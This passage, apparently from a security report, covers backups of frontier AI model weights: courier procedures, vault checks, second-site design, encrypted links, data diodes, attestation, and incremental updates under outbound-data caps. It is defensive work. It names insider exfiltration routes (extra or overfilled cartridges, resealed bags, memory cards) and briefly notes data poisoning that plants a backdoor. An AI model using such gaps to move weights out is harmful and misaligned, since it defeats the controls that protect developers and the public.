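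An insider at the station could write a second cartridge or use the free space on the approved one. The spare 4 TB on an LTO-9 cartridge could hold the weights of two more models the size of the illustrative one, and a 40 TB cartridge would have room for 13. The developer can detect an extra cartridge by checking the number of blanks against the register, as long as the count began when it bought them. An older policy from CNSS, the committee that sets policy for US national security systems, required this kind of tracking for all removable media. The station can detect extra data by reading to the end of the tape and comparing the total with the approved size.

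**Verify.** The station reads the whole cartridge back, which takes another 9.7 hours, and compares each piece with a signed list of hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. The list is about 7 MB for the illustrative checkpoint's 219,000 pieces. Vault staff can use it to check the cartridge later without a decryption key.

Staff should use a second drive to check that the tape is readable, because a badly aligned drive can write a tape that only it can read. Otherwise they would discover the fault only during a restore, after a fire had destroyed the original drive. A cartridge that fails the check may still hold most of the model, so staff must destroy it under the same rules as a good one.

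The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2025) require staff to validate digital signatures and search all text for keywords when data is exported by hand from a secret system. A keyword search finds nothing in an encrypted backup. Staff can search the small configuration files before encrypting them, but they have to rely on the signature for the weights. The guidelines also require staff to quarantine data that fails a check until someone has reviewed it.

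### Sealing, recording and leaving the building

**Seal.** Two people put the cartridge in a numbered tamper-evident bag, photograph the seal, and lock the bag in a case. A practised thief can open and reclose many commercial seals with little visible damage. Carefully comparing the seal with the photograph may reveal this, but not if the thief left no trace. A seal that looks intact is therefore weak evidence that nobody has opened the bag, and the hash list is still needed.

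Each cartridge's register entry links its serial number to the seal number, the checkpoint, the hash list, the times and the people involved. One copy of the entry stays with a department that doesn't handle media, and another goes to the vault by a separate route, so that a courier can't change both. The case label should show only a number. If an entry is missing or the two copies disagree, the developer should stop the shipment and count every cartridge before doing anything else.

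Thiergart and colleagues require a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, at every entrance and exit of the protected area. Two authorised people must be in the area at all times, and visitors need an escort. The mantrap is a good place for a guard to check the case against the register on its way out. The guard should report to someone other than the people carrying the case.

This check works well for the official cartridge but badly for anything else. A scanner may miss a memory card in a shoe, and a legitimate shipment gives the carrier an excuse for having metal and electronics on them. The developer can require carriers to leave everything else behind, but blocking the ports on machines inside is a more reliable defence than searching people at the door.

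### On the road

Two custodians from different departments travel with the case, and neither is left alone with it. The vehicle goes straight to the vault and makes no other deliveries on the way. Vault staff know the expected arrival time and raise the alarm if the case is late.

The first sign of trouble is usually an unplanned stop, a missed call or a tracker that stops reporting. A tracker that loses its signal for half an hour may only be in a tunnel. The developer should decide beforehand how long a gap in contact or custody can last before the cartridge counts as lost, because a tired custodian who has left the case in a car for ten minutes will be tempted not to mention it.

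NSA's rules for classified data at rest, the two-layer scheme described earlier, cover removable media. Version 5.0 requires users to keep devices under continuous physical control. Each organisation has to define what that means for its own work, when a device outside that control counts as lost, and when a lost device counts as found. New designs should follow version 5.1.0, from March 2026.

A sensible rule for backups is that a lost cartridge never returns to service, even if it turns up an hour later with its seal intact. The custodians destroy it, the station writes a new copy, and the developer assumes that someone has the ciphertext. This uses up one cartridge and delays the backup by a day or two, but it can't undo the exposure.

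#### Three losses

In October 2007, an official at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, posted two discs containing the child benefit records of 25 million people to the National Audit Office. The discs went by unregistered internal mail, run by a courier company, and never arrived. They were never found. The files were password-protected but not encrypted. HMRC's senior managers didn't learn of the loss until three weeks after the discs were posted, and the chairman resigned.

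In 2005, the storage company Iron Mountain lost 40 backup tapes belonging to the media company Time Warner while taking them to its vault. The tapes held unencrypted personal data on about 600,000 current and former employees. Iron Mountain had also lost other customers' tapes that year, and it urged its customers to encrypt their tapes.

The third loss was in September 2011, when someone broke into a parked car in San Antonio, Texas, and took backup tapes with the records of about 4.9 million US military patients. An employee of the contractor SAIC had been moving the tapes between government sites. Only some of the data was encrypted, and the backup system couldn't meet the federal encryption standard. The thief also took the stereo and a satellite navigation device, so they may not have wanted the data and may have thrown the tapes away. Patients sued, and in 2014 a federal judge dismissed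 most of their claims, largely because they couldn't show that anyone had misused the data.

A developer can't infer from these cases how often tapes go missing. US data breach laws generally don't require a company to announce the loss of properly encrypted data, so most publicly known losses are of unencrypted tapes. But all three losses involved ordinary carelessness with media that somebody was authorised to move. Two custodians would probably have prevented the theft in San Antonio, and an alarm for late arrivals would have cut most of HMRC's three-week delay.

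Good encryption would have made all three losses fairly harmless, though a thief who stole encrypted model weights might still obtain the key later.

### In the vault and afterwards

*Vaulting* means storing backup media in a guarded place away from the primary site. The vault's staff check each cartridge's serial number and seal against its register entry, which arrives separately. They don't need to know what the cartridge contains.

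A thief has far more time to steal a cartridge from the vault than from the vehicle carrying it. In the illustration, a cartridge spends about ten hours on the road and weeks or years in the vault. If backups are weekly and four copies are kept in storage, at least one is there at any time. Most public accounts of lost tapes, however, are about transport, where responsibility passes from one person to another.

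CNSS's policy calls for both scheduled and random inspections of removable media. Counting cases won't reveal that a thief has swapped a cartridge for a blank of the same model, so inspectors also have to open some bags, read the tapes, and reseal the bags under new numbers. Reading one tape in full takes a working day and detects both a swap and natural decay. The chip in an LTO cartridge also records the last few drives that loaded it, so an unfamiliar drive is a sign that someone has been reading the tape. A skilled thief could avoid or alter this record, so a record with no unfamiliar drives is only weak evidence that the tape hasn't been read.

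Once a newer copy has arrived at the vault and passed its checks, two people destroy the oldest copy there, which avoids another journey, and both sign the register. The usual failure is that people forget to destroy old tapes, since nobody complains about having an extra one. A monthly report can automatically list tapes that are past their destruction date.

Cutting a tape into pieces still leaves a lot of data on each piece. Fujifilm's 40 TB cartridge contains 1,337 metres of tape, so each centimetre holds about 300 MB. Fine shredding or burning is safer, and the developer should also destroy the copy's data key. Magnets can erase tapes and hard disks if they are strong enough for the newest media, but they do not erase solid-state drives.

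### What a weekly courier achieves

The newest copy counts only once it is in the vault. With one tape drive for writing and another for checking, a shipment might take:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing | 10 |
| Reading back | 10 |
| Sealing, recording and exit check | 2 |
| Waiting for custodians, and travel | 10 |
| Checks at the vault | 2 |
| Total | 34 |

That is 1.4 days, so the newest copy in the vault is 7 + 1.4 = 8.4 days old just before the next weekly copy arrives. At the earlier figure of $2 million a day, a disaster at that moment would destroy about $17 million of compute. On average the copy is 4.9 days old, so the loss would be about $10 million.

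So a weekly courier doesn't meet the 7-day recovery point, even though the process takes 34 hours, less than half of the three days assumed earlier. Splitting the checkpoint over four cartridges and writing them in parallel saves about 15 hours, but the newest off-site copy can still be 7.8 days old before the next one arrives. The developer therefore has to ship more often. With the 34-hour process, shipments can be at most 5.6 days apart. Shipping every five days meets the target with some margin, but requires 73 journeys a year instead of 52.

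The margin is useful because shipments fail. If one weekly cartridge is lost or unreadable, the newest copy can be 15.4 days old before the next one arrives, which puts $31 million at risk. The previous cartridge must therefore stay in the vault until its replacement has passed every check.

To estimate the recovery time, suppose approvals and opening the vault take 12 hours and travel to a working site takes 10. Reading the full checkpoint takes another 10 hours, so the data is available after about 32. A released model's weights alone take less than an hour and a half to read, so they would be available in just under 24 hours. This leaves half of the two-day target for loading and testing the model, if the receiving site already has suitable chips and a tape drive of the right generation.

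## Keeping a copy at a second secured site

A tape in a vault is useless until it reaches a building with suitable chips and adequate guards. Keeping the copy in such a building from the start can cut recovery time from weeks to hours. A second site can be a storage facility that cannot run the model, a storage facility with idle chips, or a data centre that already trains the model or *serves* it (answers users' prompts).

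### Three kinds of second site

If the second site only stores the checkpoint, the developer pays for premises, guards and regular checks of the media. The site needs no decryption keys, so a thief who breaks in gets only ciphertext. Recovery depends on finding chips elsewhere. By the earlier estimate, the full checkpoint is ready to use 32 hours after a disaster, but if finding a new training cluster takes 14 days, the checkpoint will sit unused for most of that time.

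**Storage with idle chips.** An NVIDIA B200 has about 180 GB of memory, so two machines with eight chips each can hold the illustrative 2 TB of weights and have almost 900 GB left for users' conversations. That is enough to keep the model running for staff and a few important customers, but not for the public. If a training run costs $2 million a day, an idle duplicate of the training cluster could cost up to $730 million a year, or somewhat less if idle chips save electricity. That is far too much to spend to avoid a 14-day delay once in 100 years. The developer can instead use the spare chips for research projects that it is willing to interrupt.

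A second site already used for training or serving gives the fastest recovery, but only if it has room for the extra work. When two equal sites share the users, each can take over from the other only if both normally run at half capacity or less. With three equal sites, each can run at up to two-thirds. The developer also has to protect weights that the site's machines can read, which is much harder than protecting an encrypted copy.

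The recovery times below are illustrative:

| Second site | Serving resumes | Training resumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage only | 2 days, with chips reserved elsewhere | 2 weeks or more | Premises and guards |
| Storage with a few idle chips | Hours, for a few users | 2 weeks or more | Unused chips |
| Already serving the model | Minutes to hours | Not possible from this copy | Spare capacity, guarding readable weights |
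| Already training a full copy | Hours | Hours, at reduced speed | A second cluster and a very fast link |

### Serving sites as backups

A developer that has released a model probably already has an off-site copy of it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, points out that weights are on tightly controlled machines during training, but finished checkpoints used for serving stay on other companies' hardware for long periods. If the training site burns down, the machines serving the model can keep answering prompts.

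But the serving copy leaves out much of what the developer would want back:

- It has no optimizer state, because answering prompts doesn't use any.
- It doesn't include unreleased checkpoints. One of these is the base model, the version before fine-tuning, from which the developer may make later releases.
- It may be less exact than the original. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, note that AI data centres increasingly use 1-byte numbers. A site that serves the illustrative model in this format holds 1 TB, and nobody can recover the precision that rounding removed.
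- It may disappear at the next update, when the operator deletes the old version to free up memory.

Getting the copy back can also be difficult. A well-protected serving site limits its own outbound data, so after a disaster the developer could have a working model there but no quick way to move it. An approved procedure for copying the model to a drive at the serving site solves this, as long as the developer arranges it beforehand. With that procedure and a rule against deleting old versions, a serving site can meet the recovery targets for a released model, but not for a training run.

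### What developers have disclosed

Developers have confirmed that they spread models over several sites, but they have published few details. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and the distances between them aren't public. *FoMoE* (2026) says that Google trained Gemini 2.5 the same way. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and deploys its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA.

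Developers usually add a second training site because power and permits are scarce at any one location, as *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) explains, rather than to keep backups. Whether the second site is also a backup depends on how the developer divides the work.

In *data parallelism*, each site has a complete copy of the model, trains it on different data and regularly combines its updates with those of the other sites. If one site is destroyed, another can continue from the last update. In *model parallelism*, each site has only part of the model. *PowerScale* (2026) says that Microsoft's "AI superfactory" works this way. Losing one of its sites would leave the others with an incomplete model, unless they also keep checkpoints of the lost part.

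*FoMoE* proposes a system for models made of many "experts", groups of weights only a few of which are used for any one word. The system assigns different experts to different data centres, which saves memory and network capacity because no site has to hold a full replica. A backup designer, however, would want each site to have one.

Even data parallelism doesn't guarantee a second saved checkpoint. *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) notes that when the copies of the model match after every step, the software needs to save only one of them. By default, it may save that one at the site with the shared storage. The other site's copy is then only in the memory of running machines and disappears if they lose power.

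*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a model across the supercomputers LUMI, Frontier and Snellius, which share neither a network nor a file system. A site that joins late adopts the current shared model and schedule, so a site rebuilt after losing everything could rejoin the same way. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, though, about 1,700 times fewer than the illustrative model.

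At the illustrative size, if each site sends 2 TB of gradients at every 10-second step, the link between the sites has to carry 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. Sites that combine their updates only every 500 steps need about 3.2 gigabits per second. Under a limit of 100 GB a day, a single 2 TB exchange would take 20 days.

### What the SL5 draft allows between sites

Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between weight enclaves but allow encrypted long-distance links in the broader SL5 network, where staff work and research experiments run. It therefore seems possible to send a checkpoint from one enclave to another through the broader network. The first enclave's cap would still limit the transfer speed, so sending the full checkpoint would take the same 140 days.

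The cap applies where data leaves the first enclave, whatever the destination, so relabelling the second site doesn't help. If that site stores only ciphertext and the keys are elsewhere, it arguably isn't a weight enclave, since nothing in it can read the weights, but the transfer to it is still capped.

The encryptors on these links, at least two in series from different suppliers, must also pass Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices. A datasheet from Thales (2023), which makes such equipment, shows how the devices fit together. Each site has an inner and an outer encryptor:

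1. The inner encryptor at the sending site encrypts the traffic.
2. The outer encryptor encrypts the result again and sends it over the long-distance line.
3. The outer encryptor at the receiving site removes the second layer.
4. The inner encryptor there removes the first and passes on the readable traffic.

Someone tapping the line has to defeat both layers. In the configuration Thales describes, the two devices work in different modes and have independently written key management, but they would not satisfy the SL5 draft because both come from Thales.

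The encryptors protect only the line between the sites. An intruder in either building can read the traffic before encryption or after decryption, unless the developer has already encrypted the backup itself.

Weight-enclave traffic must also travel in a *protected distribution system*, a hardened conduit with alarms, whenever it leaves the physically protected area. Ordinary rules for classified facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues require it for encrypted traffic too. A developer can build such a conduit between neighbouring buildings, but it is hardly practical over hundreds of kilometres. This is another obstacle to a fast backup link between an enclave and a distant site.

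#### When an encryptor fails

An encryptor that *fails closed* stops all traffic when it breaks, so nothing leaves unencrypted. This makes the link less reliable. A link with two encryptors at each end works only when all four devices do. If each one independently works 99.9 percent of the time, the link works 99.6 percent of the time and is down for about 35 hours a year.

A second chain of four devices would reduce this to about eight minutes a year, if the two chains fail independently. But it gives an attacker a second set of devices and keys to try, and it requires a switch to move traffic between the chains. A fault in that switch must never let data bypass the encryptors. Thiergart and colleagues list redundancy for fail-closed encryptors among their open questions.

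Backups need this redundancy less than distributed training does, because an outage may stop a training run but only delays a backup. If the link is down for 35 hours, the newest off-site copy will still usually be more recent than one delivered by a weekly courier. A developer who wants the link only for backups can reasonably accept one chain and some outages.

### Is a fast link worth having?

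A dedicated 100 Gbit/s line would carry the 14 TB checkpoint to the second site in 19 minutes. Using one assumes that encryptors can protect a long-distance link against a state, which the draft leaves open. If each transfer started as soon as the previous one finished, the newest complete copy would never be more than about 37 minutes old, so a disaster would destroy at most $52,000 of compute. With the weekly courier, the average loss was about $10 million.

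The line also eliminates 52 journeys a year and the risk of losing a cartridge on any of them. Because it ends at one known building, a thief who sends data over it must also read the traffic or get into the second site to steal anything. The developer could regard the two buildings as one large enclave and still cap what leaves it for the outside world.

The encrypted link between the two sites is the problem because it runs outside the guarded area and can carry all 2 TB of weights in less than three minutes at any time of day. Anyone who gets into either site can try to reach the other through it. The model's security then depends on the encryptors, their keys and their administrators, and the cap on outbound transfers is meant to avoid that dependence.

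The rarity of disasters also reduces the expected saving. If the developer loses the site once in 100 years, reducing the average loss from $10 million to almost nothing is worth about $100,000 a year, or $10,000 if the loss happens once in 1,000 years. If a theft would cost $10 billion, as in the earlier example, the link stops being worthwhile when it adds a yearly theft risk of more than 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a million for the rarer disaster. Fewer courier journeys would offset some of this risk, and counting the cost of delays would raise the saving. Even so, a fast link is hard to justify for backup alone. A developer who already has one for training has taken on most of the risk and can use it for backups at little extra cost.

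#### Deletion and corruption can use the link too

The simplest way to use a fast link is *mirroring*, in which the second site copies every change made at the first. If ransomware encrypts the checkpoints, the mirror replaces its good copies with the encrypted ones within minutes. Deletions and silently corrupted weights spread the same way. A tape stored in a safe holds older checkpoints, but nobody can damage them from the first site.

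The second site should store each checkpoint it receives as a new version, under its own accounts and deletion lock. It can't keep every version, but the latest two plus one per day for a month take up only 448 TB before redundancy. The developer can then recover from a fire with a copy that is minutes old and from an attack with an older one.

### Sites that let weights in but very little out

A *data diode* is a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) uses diodes in a design for sites that serve trained models and are meant to resist the most capable states, a security level RAND calls SL5. The design also divides each site into strictly separate parts and uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets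 its specification. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now says that developers can build such serving sites with proven technology.

The second site needs to take in a lot of data but send out very little, since weights go in once per model, prompts go in continuously, and only short answers come out. A data diode on the route for weights lets data travel only into the site, so a thief inside can't send the weights back out that way. A low cap on outbound data can limit how much leaves by the route for answers.

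Weights don't have to reach the second site over a network. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) outline a data centre with no networking, fixed software, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. Weights would presumably arrive there on physical media. Comer and Young also accept a service that is slow and sometimes unavailable, which would not suit a public chatbot but might suit an emergency copy.

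For backups, RAND's design has three drawbacks:

- **It solves the problem at only one end.** A diode into the second site doesn't get the checkpoint past the outbound cap at the first, so the developer still needs a courier or an exemption.
- **The weights are hard to get out again.** If the training site is gone, the developer can use the model at the serving site but can't easily move it to a new cluster. An exit procedure for emergencies would weaken the protection, so it needs at least as many approvals as the original copy did.
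- **It is for finished models.** A site with fixed software suits a released model whose weights no longer change. Training code changes all the time.

RAND says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

An ordinary backup store can also have a diode on its incoming line, so that the store can't send malicious commands back to the enclave. The diode also blocks acknowledgements, so the sender can't detect which pieces were lost. The sender can compensate for losses by adding redundant fragments with an erasure code, and staff at the store can confirm by phone that the copy is complete.

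Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres limit the rate of both incoming and outgoing data. A developer should check for an incoming limit before choosing a second site, because a limit of 100 GB a day would delay delivery by 140 days even if the first site had no limit.

### Using someone else's data centre

If another company owns the second site, its administrators control the machines that run the model. A *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected area of a processor, is supposed to hide its contents from them. In *attestation*, the hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. The developer releases the decryption key only if the statement matches approved conditions. NVIDIA has published a reference design that delivers models fully encrypted and uses attestation to check the receiving system.

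Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the company OPAQUE's standard for such conditions. A key broker issues a single-use challenge, checks the signed answer, and encrypts the key so that only the approved workload can open it. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. The public test suite checks only the logic, using synthetic evidence, so passing it doesn't show that a particular machine is secure. More seriously, an attacker who has extracted a signing key from the hardware can produce valid answers, and researchers have carried out physical attacks on such chips.

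Attestation protects secrecy but doesn't keep the copy available. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that its design doesn't cover attacks on availability or the security of outside storage. Attestation can also hinder recovery, because emergency replacement hardware will fail the check if the approved conditions name only the usual hardware. The developer should therefore approve some alternatives in advance, and should keep the key broker, like the wrapping key, at a third location.

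### How far away, and under whose law

The second site should be far enough from the first that one event is unlikely to affect both. The distance adds only milliseconds to a backup transfer that takes minutes, though it would slow down each exchange between machines in distributed training.

Distance is only a rough guide to whether two sites could fail together. The blackout of April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal together, so two sites 1,000 km apart there could have stopped at the same moment. Neither copy would have been destroyed, but neither site could have taken over from the other for long without its own generators. Two sites on the same river can flood together. The strikes on AWS facilities in March 2026 affected data centres over 400 km apart in the UAE and Bahrain, because both countries were within range of attacks in the same war. A developer should compare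 the two sites' electricity grids, flood maps, earthquake zones and likely enemies before comparing distances.

It is usually better to keep both sites in one country if it is large enough for them to have separate power grids and river basins. Moving the copy abroad gives another government the power to demand access, seize the storage media or forbid their return, and sending weights across a border may require an export licence. After a disaster, a few weeks' delay in a foreign court could outweigh the benefit of having the copy. If relations between the two governments break down, the developer may be unable to visit the backup site.

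There is still a case for putting the second site abroad, because a single court order, or a government that wants to take over the model, can reach every copy in one country. In a small country or one at risk of war, a single disaster could also hit both sites. A reasonable compromise is to store only encrypted weights at the foreign site and hold the keys at home, so that the foreign government could take the ciphertext but couldn't read it.

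Copies used to serve the model may end up abroad anyway. According to elsiejang1, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting complete AI systems, including models, to allied countries, often to data centres that US cloud companies would run. A developer who counts these sites as backups should ask which governments could close them.

### What a second site gives an attacker

Every extra site adds guards, technicians, cleaners and managers whom an attacker can bribe or threaten. Keeping two fully vetted people in the protected area around the clock, as the SL5 draft requires, takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

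A storage-only site needs fewer people because it can be empty most of the time. The facility rules that the draft builds on require guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secret material is in approved safes, and within 5 minutes if it is in the open. A storage site can qualify for the 15-minute limit because tapes, unlike a running cluster, fit in a safe.

A second site also needs its own power equipment, cooling and network devices. Buying the same equipment as the first site exposes both sites to the same hidden flaws. Buying different equipment avoids this but increases the number of suppliers that an attacker can try to compromise. Because the copy is meant to survive, different equipment is probably better, particularly for the storage system and its login service.

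Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights from the first site. A second site with readable weights and equally good security raises the total to about 2 percent. If the chance at the second site is 5 percent, the total is about 6 percent, and spending more on the first site cannot bring it below 5 percent. In a newsletter, elsiejang1 similarly writes that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre.

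The harm from a break-in at the weaker site depends on what data is decrypted there. If the site only stores encrypted checkpoints, a thief still needs a key to read them. If it serves the model, the thief can get the finished weights. If it trains the model, the thief can also get the optimizer state and training code, and can tamper with the run. A developer who can't afford equal security at both sites should therefore use the weaker one only for encrypted storage and keep the keys well away from it.

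Extra sites also complicate any future agreement between countries to monitor the use of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights in the data centre that trained them and "maybe a few other data centers", because inspectors would have to monitor every place that can run the model. Adding a second site is consistent with that suggestion, though adding a dozen sites to serve the model might not be.

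The developer should start preparing the second site before training begins. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that an organisation can put them in place within six to 12 months. The illustrative training run takes 100 days, so if preparation and training start together, the model will be finished before the site is ready.

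## Sending less than the full weights

Couriers, vaults and second sites all have to handle the complete weights or checkpoint. If the developer can rebuild the model from something much smaller, the backup might fit under the outbound limit without drives or a fast link. One candidate is the model's recipe (its training data, code, random seeds, settings and logs), which the developer can use to train the model again.

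### Training the model again

The recipe fits easily within the outbound limit, since the code and logs are small and a copy of the training data can stay outside the enclave from the start. However, recovery means repeating the whole training run, which in the illustration costs $200 million and takes 100 days, plus the time to find chips. That is far too slow for a released model with users waiting, but having the recipe saves the developer from also repeating much of the research.

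Training again usually produces a different model, mainly because of rounding. Computers round the result of almost every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.008:

- (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 = 1, because each addition rounds back down to 1
- 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) ≈ 1.008, because 0.006 is large enough to round up

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, which can slightly change the result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes of such differences. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed gives different random numbers on different chips, and changing the number of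 GPUs usually changes the order of the training data. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow over a long run.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed all these causes for a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Their software fixes the order of every sum, calculates each random number from the seed and a position, and reads the data in an order that doesn't depend on cluster size. Anyone can recompute any step of the run on a single ordinary machine and get the same bits.

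The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs and cost about five times as much as it would have with optimised standard software. Keeping the cost that low required doing much of the arithmetic in a 1-byte format, which left the model with somewhat higher error than an ordinary 2-byte version. With 2-byte arithmetic, the reproducible software was about 12 times slower on one machine.

Making the illustrative run exactly reproducible, at five times the cost, would raise its price from $200 million to $1 billion. The developer would spend an extra $800 million to protect against a $200 million loss. Exact reproducibility may be worth paying for when outsiders need to check how a company trained its model, but it makes no sense as a backup.

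*Deterministic* training gives a weaker guarantee but adds less overhead. Its results are identical on the same hardware with the same software, but not on a different type of chip. *DASH* (2026) reports that industry increasingly uses it because it helps engineers diagnose runs that go wrong. A deterministic mode for attention, the part of a model that relates words to each other, reduces throughput by up to 37.9 percent. *DASH* recovers some of the lost throughput through better scheduling, which makes one part of the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. After a disaster, though, the developer would need the same chips in the same arrangement at another site, and might have to use whatever chips are available.

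Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to repeat. In this later stage of training, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. One different word in an answer can change the rest of the run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, software for running models, reduced the throughput lost by making answers deterministic from about 61.5 to 34.35 percent. The team and another project then made RL training fully reproducible. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility is a "tractable engineering problem".

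A developer can probably reproduce the arithmetic of a training run exactly, but large runs also depend on people and outside systems. Engineers go back to earlier checkpoints and skip bad data, human raters change their minds, and websites that the model used during training disappear. If the logs miss one of these events, retraining will produce a different model even when the arithmetic is exact. The developer should therefore treat a retrained model as a new one and repeat the safety tests before releasing it.

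#### What a stolen recipe gives away

Donaghy and colleagues note that someone with enough resources can train a similar model from published data and a published recipe. The same applies to a stolen recipe, which would be of little use to a criminal group without $200 million of compute but very useful to a rival developer or a state with its own chips. For such a developer or state, the recipe may be worth more than the weights, because they could also learn from it how to train the next model, and from the logs which experiments failed.

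The outbound limit does little to protect the training recipe. At 100 GB a day, 4 GB of code and logs can be sent out in about an hour, and a copy of the training data is already off-site. That data may also contain personal information or licensed text. The developer should encrypt the recipe and protect the keys as carefully as those for a checkpoint.

Someone who can alter the off-site data may be able to compromise the retrained model without stealing anything. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Before retraining, the developer should check the data against a signed list of hashes stored separately.

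### Sending only what has changed

Once a courier has delivered one full copy off-site, later backups can contain just the weights that have changed. The size of these updates depends on the kind of training.

The best evidence on sending less than the full weights comes from reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, one group of machines usually adjusts the weights while another generates the answers, so the second group needs the new weights every few steps. Several teams have therefore looked for ways to send smaller updates. A backup could use the same updates, though the teams weren't designing them for that.

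*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of the 2-byte weights stay exactly the same from one training step to the next. The training software computes an update for nearly all of them, but most updates are too small to show after the rounding described earlier. A bfloat16 weight of 0.01 changes only if the update is larger than about 0.00004. At the paper's learning rate, a typical update is 0.000003, so it takes about 13 updates in the same direction to change the weight.

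Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, report similar results for larger models:

| Work | Models tested | Share of 2-byte weights changed | Update compared with full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | about 1% per step | 108 MB instead of 14 GB (7 billion) |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 to 671 billion | 0.6–0.7% per step (30 billion) | 31 GB instead of 1,342 GB (671 billion, projected) |
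| Peng and colleagues | 8 and 30 billion | under 2% between versions | 2.5–2.9 GB instead of 44.5 GB (30 billion) |

These updates can be exact. Hu and colleagues compared the rebuilt weights with a full transfer throughout a 500-step run, and every bit matched. They also mention that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described RL across several locations, where each cluster rebuilds the weights from a chain of changes in cloud storage. This is already close to an off-site backup.

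#### The sum for the illustrative model

An update has to list the position and new value of every changed weight. Hu and colleagues calculate that this takes about 3.2 bytes per changed weight after compression: 2 bytes for the distance from the previous changed weight and 1.2 for the value. At a round 3 bytes, the illustrative model of 1 trillion parameters gives:

- 1 percent changed: 10 billion × 3 bytes = 30 GB, or about 7 hours at 100 GB a day
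- 20 percent changed: 200 billion × 3 bytes = 600 GB, or 6 days

With a daily 30 GB update, the newest copy is at most about 1.3 days old, compared with 8.4 days for the weekly courier. With 600 GB updates sent one after another, the newest copy can be 12 days old. If more than 67 percent of the weights have changed, a full copy is smaller than the update.

The developer only needs to send the difference between today's weights and the last version sent, not every step. That difference is larger than the change from a single step. Miahi and Belilovsky found over 98 percent of weights unchanged after eight steps. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models before and after an entire RL stage and finds 70 to 95 percent unchanged. It ignores very small changes, so an exact comparison could find more changed weights. Based on its figures,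 the changes from a whole RL stage would total 150 to 900 GB for the illustrative model.

A day of RL should fall somewhere between these results. The number of changed weights grows more slowly than adding up the steps would suggest, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth step in one of Hu and colleagues' runs, about three quarters of the weights that changed had changed before. The limit of 100 GB a day allows changes to 3.3 percent of the weights, and the developer should measure how many change over a few days of real training before relying on the updates to fit.

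#### What the updates leave out

The updates contain only the 2-byte weights. Hu and colleagues found that over 99 percent of the full-precision weights changed at every step, because few of the small changes are lost to rounding. Adam's averages change constantly too, so the developer can't send the other 12 TB of the checkpoint this way. After a disaster, the developer would have to restart from the 2-byte weights alone.

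A chain of updates is also fragile, since one missing update can leave some weights out of date in every later version. Miahi and Belilovsky send new values instead of differences, so that rounding errors don't build up, and check each transfer with a checksum. For a backup, the developer should also send a fresh full copy by courier, perhaps once a month, and keep the old chain until the new copy has passed its checks. Thirty daily updates of 30 GB each take up 900 GB. The off-site store can keep the updates encrypted and unapplied until a restore, so it never needs the keys.

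To find the changes, the enclave has to keep the last version it sent. Peng and colleagues avoid this by running Adam's formula backwards to reconstruct the old weights, which saves memory but can introduce rounding errors. A backup system can easily spare 2 TB of disk for an exact copy.

#### Why this fails for pretraining

In *pretraining*, the long first stage, the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Learning rates are 100 to 1,000 times higher than in RL, according to Miahi and Belilovsky. At 100 times the rate, a typical update is 0.0003, more than seven times the size needed to change a weight of 0.01. An update that large can change weights of up to about 0.08 in a single step, and 95 percent of the weights in the five models Miahi and Belilovsky examined were below 0.06.

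After a day of pretraining, which takes thousands of steps, hardly any weight will be the same. An update at 3 bytes per weight would be about 3 TB, which is larger than the 2 TB of weights. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, also leaves only about 5 to 15 percent of weights unchanged.

The exception is fine-tuning with small *adapters*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. For a layer with 100 million weights in a square grid, a typical adapter has 320,000 numbers, or 0.3 percent as many. The developer can send the whole adapter every day, but checkpoints from a pretraining run still have to go by courier.

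### Compressing the weights

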